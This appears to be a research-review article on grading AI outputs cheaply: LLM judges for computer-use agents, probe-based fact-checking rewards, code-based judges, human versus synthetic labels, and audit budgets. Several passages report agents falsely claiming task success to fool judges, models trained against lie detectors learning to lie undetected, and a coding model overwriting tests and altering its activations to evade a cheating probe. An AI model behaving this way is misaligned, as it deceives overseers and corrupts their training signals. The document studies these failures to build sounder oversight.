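In two-thirds of the wrong verdicts across all the judges, the judge accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished. Judges seem to rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Greenblatt had seen the same weakness when misleading reports convinced his AI reviewers that a project had succeeded. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn that claiming success is rewarded as much as achieving it.

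Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost.

### An open judge for computer tasks

Labeling 100,000 runs by hand at 47 minutes each would take about 78,000 hours. To train OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues instead collected more than 300,000 verdicts from strong LLM judges and kept only the runs on which almost all the judges agreed. They trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 97,000 examples that included a judge's reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on failed runs that looked like successes.

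The 9-billion-parameter model went from catching 14% of hard failures to 58%. It also did well on three older benchmarks it hadn't trained on, where Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's own verifiers. The larger model was only slightly better on the hard runs and no better overall.

The savings are large enough to matter in training. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Opus. At $100 per 1,019 runs, though, the Opus figure should be about $5,000.

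However, training only on runs where the judges agree excludes many of the difficult cases and still includes any mistake that all the judges share.

High accuracy on recorded runs also doesn't guarantee good results in training. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* compares three judges built from the same 32-billion-parameter model. One learned from answers by the small Qwen model that it would later train, and the others learned from answers by different models. All three got better at judging the kind of answers they had learned from, but only the first judge's training led to a better Qwen model. OS-Shepherd learned from the runs of many agents, so a developer should test it on the agent it will train.

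### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner and colleagues included GPT oss 120B among their inexpensive judges, Mahmoud and colleagues used it as their strong judge, and Liu and colleagues used it as the standard for all the other judges. Whether a judge counts as weak therefore depends on what a study compares it with, so calling a judge weak doesn't explain why cheap judges work in some experiments and fail in others.

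Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. When errors are random, they multiply the strength of the training signal by

J = 1 − share of bad answers accepted − share of good answers rejected

On OSReward's hard runs, J is 0.40 for Opus, 0.30 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.24 for OS-Shepherd-9B. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash would be the better of the two cheap judges to train with, even though OS-Shepherd is more accurate on those runs. OS-Shepherd is a strict judge, so the large share of failed runs raises its accuracy.

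But J doesn't measure whether the trained model can learn to cause an error. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final mathematics accuracy only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the grader wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. On computer tasks, a false success may be the more dangerous error, because an agent can end every run by confidently claiming it succeeded. OS-Shepherd's strictness could then matter more than J indicates. User ratings have the same weakness, since a model can add flattery to any answer.

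Explicit criteria limit how much a model can gain from a single grading mistake. If a rubric has 11 equally weighted criteria, wrongly crediting one adds about 9 points out of 100, while wrongly marking a failed computer task as a success gives the model the full reward. This may help explain why Plesner and colleagues trained models well with Gemma 4 26B as the judge, although it agreed with the reference judges on only 79% of criteria. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before.

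Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each request, but the chat models still fooled the judge. It gave only one overall score, so a model could raise the whole score by misleading it once.

Grading each criterion separately doesn't always keep a weak judge from being fooled either. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded medical answers one criterion at a time. The reference judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65% later. Across the study's runs, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer had supplied only one. Splitting such criteria in two should make them easier to grade correctly.

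Training length probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A run that ended at step 100 would have missed this decline and stopped long before Liu and colleagues' Llama model began to score so well. Steps differ in size between studies, so step counts are only roughly comparable. Chance also matters, since in another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, 5 of 10 repeated runs with the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps.

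Mahmoud and colleagues found an inexpensive way to tell when to stop training. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap between the two likelihoods was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. The weak judge's scores didn't show when to stop, because they were still rising at the end.

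A cheap judge is also useful only on cases it can handle, and training can make those rarer. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for AI in general, then in a year judging OSReward's runs with Opus will cost about $8, but the agents' failures may also be harder to spot by then.

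The studies also differ in who judged whether training had worked. People labeled OSReward's runs and found the misleading answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, whereas Plesner and colleagues relied on three LLM judges from different companies. Using models from several companies is safer than using one, but Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

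These results support using a cheap judge when it is more capable than the model it grades, gives a separate verdict on each clear criterion, and is used for a short run. For longer runs, or for work where a failure can look like a success, the developer needs evidence from the run itself. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. If an expert review costs $10, checking 200 answers that the judge passed at each of those two points would cost $4,000. That would usually be enough to detect a rise in wrongly passed answers from 10% to 20%.

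## Using a model's internal signals to make fact-checking cheaper

A laboratory that can't afford a good grader can use a weaker one or try to get nearly the same verdicts for less. One way is to pay once for expensive grades on a sample of answers, then train a cheap grader to imitate them. Reward models already imitate people's preferences this way. In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used this method for fact-checking.

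Checking a long answer takes a lot of time and computation because it contains so many claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh et al., 2025) describes how a standard automatic checker works. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists every claim that can be checked. The checker then searches the web for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. An average answer has 14 sentences and 23 such claims, so the checker makes 14 model calls to find the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them. This takes about 100 seconds. At that speed, checking the 512 answers in one step of R1-Zero's training one after another would take about 14 hours.

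*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) concludes that such checkers are too slow to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. An LLM judge without web search can't replace them, because even the best models get facts wrong.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the slow checker in a single pass. It was 6.6 times faster, and its scores for individual answers correlated with the original's at 0.80, but it still ran a web search for every sentence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches during training by preparing checklists and reward models in advance. The preparation takes 20 hours, but it cuts grading from 1,056 seconds per training step to 127, so the method saves time overall after about 78 steps.

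### How Goodfire turned fact-checks into a reward

As a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a claim is false. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations.

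Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied this to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They first collected expensive grades. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history, with about 65 checkable claims in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the claims and checked each one twice using web search, and the researchers kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not, and 12% couldn't be settled.

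For each unsupported claim, Gemma had to write a sentence keeping, correcting or withdrawing it. Gemini graded about 660,000 of these corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers then trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. The first finds where each claim begins and ends, and the second estimates the chance that the claim is false. Given one true and one false claim, the second probe gave the false one the higher score 94% of the time. The other two probes grade corrections and retractions.

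In each step of reinforcement learning, Gemma writes new answers and the first two probes pick out 1,024 suspect claims. Gemma then writes 32 responses to each claim, and the matching probe scores them. A copy of the original Gemma also rejects responses that are unreadable or too vague. The maximum reward is 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction, because expressing doubt is easier to learn than supplying the right fact.

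Prasad and colleagues tested simply asking Gemma to rate its own corrections in writing. They had the untrained model write 256 responses to each false claim it had been caught making, then picked one using either the probes or Gemma's ratings. The responses picked with the probes dealt properly with 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for those picked with the ratings. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than it had before the training.

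So the activations contain information that Gemma doesn't use when asked directly. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons. A model also learns to write fiction, so it may not treat accuracy as the goal. Or the part of the model that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the answer.

### What the $3,818 leaves out

The first 300 steps of training took 9.8 million grades. Gemini's web search cost $35 per 1,000 requests, so using it for every grade would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Computing the rewards with the probe pipeline took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU per hour. Each grade therefore cost 0.04 cents instead of 3.5 cents, which is the basis for the paper's claim that a grade is about 90 times cheaper.

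But the $3,818 doesn't include the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, so checking 5 million claims twice took about a million requests. If each request cost one search fee, the checks cost about $35,000, and grading the corrections and retractions adds $23,000. The first run then costs about $62,000 in total, and the saving falls from 90-fold to between five- and sixfold.

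On these figures, the savings from the probes cover their cost after about 51 steps. Reusing them for ten runs would raise the saving to about 36-fold. The true saving is probably somewhat larger, because the $344,064 excludes what Google charges for the text Gemini reads and writes.

### Where the 58% reduction came from

On 999 new questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The next table, calculated from the paper's detailed results, shows how much each part contributed.

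| System | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after counting what the corrections fixed | 7.4 | 58% |

Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model on its own. To get the rest, a developer has to keep the probes running while the model writes, stop it at each suspect claim, have it write 32 possible responses, and insert the best one. Inserting corrections makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer, which accounts for 35 points. The remaining 13 come from the errors the corrections fix, minus the true claims they spoil.

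Much of this reduction required no reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same probes and one inserted response per suspect claim, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training Gemma to imitate examples from the labeled data raised that to 39% in a single run. Without the probes and inserted responses, the trained model achieves only the 10% reduction, a modest gain for the labeling involved.

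Training also made the model less likely to stand by true claims that the probes flag by mistake, about one per answer. The original Gemma stood by about 38% of these claims, but the trained model stood by almost none. Keeping a flagged claim never earned a reward, so the model lost this tendency, much as models trained on mathematics lost the tendency to decline to answer.

In one answer, the model correctly fixed a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. It later said it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting its own statements. About 3% of answers became incoherent in this way.

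On its own, the model made about as many claims as before, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. A bigger concern is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and measured the result, so any mistakes it makes consistently would go unnoticed. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong.

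### Replacing a judge with programs

Ordinary code can also be a cheap substitute for an LLM judge. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short programs that score an answer, each based on one of ten rubrics. One program measures whether an answer stays on topic by comparing the words in its different parts. They set each program's threshold using 500 labeled examples, kept the most accurate programs, and combined their votes. When the combined vote is inconclusive, the system can pass the case to an LLM judge.

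Writing the 80 programs cost $7.21, while GPT-4's labels for 20,000 pairs of answers cost an estimated $363.97. At that rate, the programs become cheaper than GPT-4 after about 400 pairs. The programs matched the reference labels on 78% of pairs across five datasets, compared with 86% for GPT-5.

Huang and colleagues also used the programs' labels to train reward models. These models scored 56% and 62% on RewardBench, a public test, while models trained on GPT-4's labels scored 52% and 58%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so none of the four did well. But on new examples from the training datasets, the models trained on GPT-4's labels were 5 to 7 points more accurate.

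An advantage of programs is that people can read and fix them. When the researchers found that extra formatting changed 23% of verdicts, a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullets and numbered lists, and the share fell to 14%. The repair was only partial, because the more heavily formatted answer still won slightly more often than before.

Programs like these are suited to measuring surface qualities of a text, but they can't verify a date without looking it up. A model trained against them might also learn to optimize for word counts and topic overlap. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the programs to label existing answers, not to reward a model during reinforcement learning.

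### Can a model learn to fool its probes?

A model trained against a probe could evade it by wording false claims in ways the probe misclassifies. The model could also change its activations so that they no longer reveal that a claim is false. Safety researchers worry more about the second possibility because they hope to use probes to check finished models for deception.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. They also found no sign that it had learned to fool the probes through wording. Gemini graded the corrections higher as training went on, and after training the probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change this.

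An earlier experiment is less reassuring. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a lie detector on 5% of their examples, as a substitute for expensive labels on the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, lying earns

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

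on average, so the truth should pay better once t exceeds one-third. Even when set to raise almost no false alarms, the detector caught about 35% of lies in the test data. Yet some models trained with reinforcement learning ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers.

The formula assumes every lie is equally likely to be caught, but a model can learn which lies get through. Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the original model's activations, so running the detector on a frozen copy doesn't prevent this. Their models stayed honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when training kept them close enough to an honest starting point.

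In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran their probes on the model being trained rather than on a frozen copy. They gave a small Qwen model programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalized it whenever a probe detected cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first found cheats that the probe missed, and its activations later changed as well.

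As with LLM judges, random mistakes did less harm than systematic ones. A monitor that made random mistakes did better than a real monitor of the same accuracy. Discarding suspicious attempts instead of penalizing them also helped. The probe then had less influence on the reward, and the model stopped changing its activations, although it still found cheats that the probe missed.

Wong and colleagues then tested their improvements on two other tasks. In medical conversations, a redesigned probe reduced sycophancy to the level of a model that had never been rewarded for it. On short biographies, which are closer to Goodfire's task, the probe cut hallucination by only 9 points, while a strong LLM judge cut it by 86. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model produced during training.

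That result means Goodfire's success may depend on its setup, but it doesn't refute Goodfire's result. Wong and colleagues rewarded the model for including more facts, which encouraged it to invent them, and trained their probe on a different kind of text. Independent researchers should test Goodfire's method in longer runs, especially since the company has a commercial interest in it. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong post, Goodfire has reproduced the method on Silico, its training platform.

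Some critics oppose this kind of training altogether. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, another LessWrong post, repeats a common warning that optimizing against a tool for reading a model's internals eventually ruins the tool. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* replies that nobody yet knows how easily this happens. Its author worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which might produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays frozen, developers could probably still train a new one on the finished model. A commenter adds that a reward model is much like a probe on a model's last layer, and that labs have trained against reward models for years.

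### Which behaviors have a good grade to copy

This approach needs an expensive grader that people can trust and activations that reflect its verdicts. Like a reward model, the probe must also stay accurate long enough for the savings on grading to cover the cost of its labels.

Internal signals are well suited to checking claims about well-documented facts. Prasad and colleagues propose trying them next on sycophancy and needless length, and Wong and colleagues' medical results give some support for using them on sycophancy. A careful reader can usually judge whether a response is sycophantic or needlessly long.

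A probe is less useful for mistakes the model learned as fact. If Gemma learned a wrong date in pretraining, its activations may look the same as for a right one. This may be one reason the probes missed 44% of false claims in the full system. Activations can also be related to success without being a useful guide to it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found internal signals in a robot's control model that seemed to correlate with success, but choosing actions that raised them didn't make the robot succeed more often.

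For some behaviors, no amount of money can buy a trustworthy grade for a probe to copy. A probe for the long-term value of a research idea, for example, could learn only experts' guesses. Honesty is also hard to grade, because an outsider often can't tell whether a model is lying or mistaken. Cundy and Gleave got reliable labels by counting an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* expresses distrust of all existing lie detectors.

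## Dividing a fixed budget between human and automatic grades

After dividing its money among tasks, a laboratory still has to decide how to grade each one. With $1,000 it can buy about 770 preference labels from people, or tens of thousands from an LLM judge. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on each kind of label and compared the resulting models. Most earlier comparisons used equal numbers of examples, which leaves out the difference in price.

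The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to hold helpful conversations and to summarize Reddit posts. Each training example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. Each model first learns to imitate the preferred answers, then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

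The human examples came from public datasets, and Banerjee and colleagues priced them at $1.30 each. For the synthetic examples, a small model wrote the conversations and two candidate answers, and a larger one judged which answer was better. Each synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summarization examples |
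|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Judging made up about 99% of the synthetic cost because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of those votes agreed with the majority, so most of them did not affect the outcome. With one vote per pair, an example would have cost about 0.05 cents.

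### Early gains from synthetic labels, late gains from human ones

Another LLM judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

Synthetic labels produced most of their gains within the first $200 to $400 of spending, and within the first $100 on summaries. After that, win rates leveled off or fell. OLMo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A program can count these unfinished answers at almost no cost, so a sharp rise is a useful warning, though a steady count doesn't prove that more training is safe.

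Human labels helped little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, the best human source for helpfulness, the HelpSteer3 dataset, beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for OLMo. On summaries, human labels never matched the synthetic results. Qwen already had a 41% win rate before training, and training on 230 human examples cut it to 20%. It took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to return to 41%, and 12,000 raised it only to 53%.

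Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the gains from synthetic labels level off because one small model wrote all the conversations and one judge graded them, so spending more adds similar data. Human labels also varied in quality. In one dataset, preferences were inferred from Reddit comment scores, which depend on visibility and humor as well as helpfulness. Models trained on it performed worse than they had before the training.

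Several features of the study may favor the synthetic labels. An LLM judge measured success, and it may favor the same kinds of outputs as the LLM judge that made the labels. Two of the researchers checked the evaluating judge on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but only 60% of the time on summaries. Its instructions for summaries also put brevity ahead of coverage, and models trained on synthetic labels averaged 92 tokens per summary, against 213 for those trained on human labels. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on a mixture of the two wrote the shortest summaries and did worse.

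The human and synthetic examples also contain different answers, so the study compares whole datasets, not just graders. The human summarization data dates from 2020, and the models learned to imitate its summaries. Part of the synthetic advantage may therefore come from better writing by a newer model. A study could separate the two effects by having both people and the LLM judge label the same pairs.

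The human price is also uncertain. It comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers in up to 45,000 conversations, a different job from comparing two summaries. The pattern holds for any price between $1.00 and $1.60. At the top of Lambert's range, above $10, the 10,000 human labels would have cost over $100,000 instead of $13,000. The models were also small, and a more capable generator or judge could raise the level at which synthetic labels stop helping.

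### Why mixing helps an audit but not a training run

Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic labels, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human labels. On helpfulness, synthetic examples still outnumbered human ones. With 95% spent on human labels, the budget covered 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones. With 99%, it covered 9,900 and about 13,000. Synthetic summaries cost nearly twice as much per example, so the budget covered about 33,500 of them at the 95% split and 6,700 at the 99% split.

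No mixture of human and synthetic labels had a higher average win rate than the better of the two used alone, and some did worse than both. Llama's summaries had a win rate of 72% with synthetic labels, 59% with human labels and 52% to 56% with mixtures. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where the better of two runs slightly beat the best human-only average at two of the splits.

In these mixtures, people and the judge labeled different examples, so the human labels could not be used to identify the judge's errors during training. Each example pulled the model toward the standard of the source that labeled it. Human labels tend to be less biased, so including them dilutes the judge's bias, but it does not provide a measure of that bias.

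An audit has a different purpose. The laboratory wants to know the average quality of a model's answers, such as the share of medical answers that a physician would accept. If physicians regrade a random sample of the answers the judge has graded, the laboratory can measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

estimate = average cheap grade on all items + average of (human grade − cheap grade) on the items with both

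Say an automatic judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random 500 of them, it accepts 81% and the physicians accept 70%. The judge's rate on the sample is 11 points too high, so subtracting 11 points from 80% gives an estimate of 69% for all 10,000 answers. Statisticians call this double sampling. As long as the laboratory picks the sample at random, even a poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, although it makes the estimate less precise.

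Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticizes the more common practice of collecting human grades only to check that an LLM judge agrees with people, then discarding them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that the 95% confidence intervals around raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repeated trials. After they corrected the scores using a stronger grader's scores on a small share of the answers, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

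That stronger grader was GPT-5, so the experiment tests the statistics more than it tests agreement with people. In the same experiment, a correction learned from one model's answers worked for three other models but overstated the quality of a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. A small audit of each new model exposes such failures.

### How many items to grade twice

Suppose a cheap grade costs c and a human grade costs h. The laboratory buys cheap grades for N items and human grades for n of them. The correlation between the two graders is ρ, and σ² is the variance of the human grades. If the laboratory rescales the cheap grades to predict the human ones as closely as possible, the variance of its estimate is

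variance = σ² × ((1 − ρ²) ÷ n + ρ² ÷ N)

The first term is the part of human judgment that the automatic grades can't predict, and only more human grades reduce it. More automatic grades reduce the second term.

At the best split, the last dollar spent on each kind of grade reduces the variance equally. One more dollar of human grades reduces it in proportion to (1 − ρ²) ÷ (h × n²), and one more dollar of cheap grades in proportion to ρ² ÷ (c × N²). Setting these equal gives

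n ÷ N = √( ((1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ²) × (c ÷ h) )

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule in terms of the cheap grader's average squared error.

With a correlation of 0.8 and human grades 100 times as expensive, the ratio of human to automatic grades is √(0.5625 × 0.01), or 0.075. The laboratory gets a human grade for 7.5% of the items and spends 88% of its budget on those grades. If a human grade costs $1 and an automatic grade costs one cent, $1,000 buys 882 human grades and 11,765 automatic ones. The variance is about 46% of what 1,000 human grades would give, and matching that precision with human grades alone would cost about $2,160.

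The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between graders | Cheap grades | Human grades | Share of money for human grades | Variance compared with human grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4,182 | 958 | 96% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 6,977 | 930 | 93% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 11,765 | 882 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 17,114 | 829 | 83% | 28% |

A better judge reduces the variance much more than a cheaper one. If the price of a cheap grade fell 13-fold and the correlation stayed at 0.8, the variance would drop only from 46% to 39%, and even if those grades were free, it would still be 36%. Raising the correlation to 0.9 at the original price would cut it to 28%.

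Double sampling can also waste money. If a human grade costs 100 times as much as an automatic one, double sampling beats human grades alone once the correlation between the two kinds of grade exceeds about 0.2. If a human grade costs only four times as much, the correlation has to exceed 0.8.

Kim starts with the precision a study needs and calculates how many human grades are required to reach it. If the study would need 200 human grades without an automatic judge, and the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in human grades, then 65 human grades are enough when the judge scores 2,000 items. The study still needs at least 60 human grades no matter how many more items the judge scores.

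The judge's reliability can differ a lot within one task. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement. A laboratory should buy more human grades for the aspects the judge grades less reliably. In Kim's example, the judge explains 80% of the variation on one half of the items and 30% on the other. The best plan uses 33 human grades for the first half and 61 for the second, 94 in total. Giving both halves the same share takes only slightly more, about 101, but a poorly chosen plan with the same precision takes 195.

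A budget can also include a third kind of grade, in which a person compares two automatic guesses. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers two AI models that each guess the label for free. A person can say which guess is closer to the truth for a low price, or supply the true label for a higher price. The paper shows that the estimate becomes unreliable without a meaningful share of true labels, however many comparisons the laboratory buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price, so the best plan sometimes leaves them out.

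### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier grader

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which items get the expensive grade. Another way is escalation, where a cheap grader handles most cases and sends on the ones where its confidence is low or a mistake would do serious harm.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) graded pairs of answers with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text, and sent a pair to GPT-6 Astra when JEV's confidence fell below a threshold. JEV costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 costs $12.18. Of 1,610 pairs, 31% went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

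The saving shrinks as grading gets harder. On 570 pairs from two new sets of questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to escalate 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the price. JEV did well when the verdict was clear from the text, as with a refusal or a claim that the supplied evidence contradicts, but badly when it had to work out the answer, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

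Escalation can also supply rewards during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a reward model that measures how far a pair of answers is from its training data. It scores familiar pairs itself and sends unfamiliar ones to a strong LLM judge. With the same number of calls to the judge, this produced more accurate grades and better models after training than sending randomly chosen pairs. The reward model doesn't escalate a pair just because the answers are close in quality, since a stronger judge may add little in those cases.

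People can play the same role when they label training data. In *CoAnnotating* (2023), ChatGPT labeled the news articles it was most certain about and people labeled the rest. This cut the cost of topic labeling by a third without lowering label quality. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a language model labels every item and criticizes its own labels, and people then check the suspicious ones. If the model mislabels 15% of items, the ideal human budget covers only those items. But the criticism misses some errors, which lowers the accuracy of the model trained on the labels. On four of six datasets, a human budget 10% above the ideal nearly eliminated this loss.

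Banerjee and colleagues didn't target human labels in this way in their mixtures, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from targeting. Their mixtures kept the wrong automatic labels, whereas replacing one with a human label removes an error from the training data.

How doubtful should a case be before a laboratory asks a person? Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that, for a fixed number of questions, the best policy is to ask where the expected reduction in error is largest. This isn't always where the model is least certain, because the person may be just as uncertain. When some errors matter more than others, a laboratory can escalate whenever

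chance of an error that the person would fix × cost of the error > price of asking

If a human review costs $10, an automatic grade is worth escalating when its chance of being wrong is above 10% for a mistake that would cost $100, or above 0.1% for one that would cost $10,000. No LLM judge's stated confidence is reliable enough to tell 0.1% from 1%, so it is safer to escalate grades on dangerous subjects, such as drug doses, regardless of the judge's confidence.

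Pugnana and colleagues also argue that handing the whole case to a person can waste what the model knows. If the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, and the model knows one and the expert knows the other, each alone is right half the time, and choosing between them does no better. If the expert tells the model the missing fact, the model is always right. In legal grading, a lawyer might only need to tell the LLM judge whether a cited case is still good law, which takes less time than reading the memo.

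A rubric allows a similar saving, because an answer that fails one essential criterion can be rejected without checking the rest. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that screens answers with inexpensive checks and reserves expensive ones for answers that could still pass every check. The method chooses among finished answers, but a laboratory could order the checks in a training rubric the same way.

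### When the cheap grader is confidently wrong

Escalation doesn't catch the cheap grader's high-confidence mistakes, because those cases never reach the better grader. JEV's confidence is fairly informative on ordinary comparisons. In the two main preference tests, only 12% to 21% of its errors had a confidence of 90% or more. But among pairs with that level of confidence, JEV was wrong on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

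Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on general responses that graders had nothing to check against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on factual errors only 54% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. A laboratory that escalated only low-confidence verdicts would accept most of these, and escalating the rest to GPT-5.4 would hardly help.

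A second LLM judge may repeat the first judge's confident mistakes, even if the second is better on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave 84 of JEV's confident errors to three other LLM judges. The three judges chose the same wrong answer about 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

Training makes this worse. If elaborate writing leads the automatic grader to confident but wrong verdicts, a model in training can learn to write elaborately, and fewer of its bad answers will look doubtful enough to escalate to human graders. A laboratory could easily mistake the resulting fall in the escalation rate for progress.

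The remedy is to regrade some of the confident cases as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues give every item some chance of an expensive grade, proportional to the square root of the cheap grader's expected squared error, so an item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to get one. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the item always gets one. The estimate gives more weight to items that were less likely to get an expensive grade, so it stays unbiased even if the uncertainty figures are wrong.

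In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, this method reached the target precision at about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive grader. Both graders were AI models, and the researchers had data from similar comparisons to set the sampling rates. Without such data, they had to begin with 200 expensive grades, and the gains were smaller. On most datasets, sampling by uncertainty was only slightly better than random sampling, because the cheap grader's uncertainty didn't predict its errors well enough. Random sampling is therefore a good default for a laboratory with a new AI grader.

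### Dividing $50,000 for medical answers

Suppose a laboratory has $50,000 to spend on grading a model that answers medical questions, and already has a rubric for each question. It plans 1,000 training steps with 512 answers each, the batch size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. An LLM judge costs one cent per answer, a stronger judge costs 10 cents, and a physician's review costs $10. The LLM judge's grades have a correlation of 0.8 with physicians' grades, and physicians would accept about half the answers. These figures are all assumptions, and a separate budget covers the cost of producing the answers.

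| Use | Number of grades | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge grades every training answer | 512,000 | $5,120 |
| Stronger judge regrades the 10% with the least certain verdicts | 51,200 | $5,120 |
| LLM judge grades new answers in four audits | 20,000 | $200 |
| Physicians regrade a random sample in each audit | 1,600 | $16,000 |
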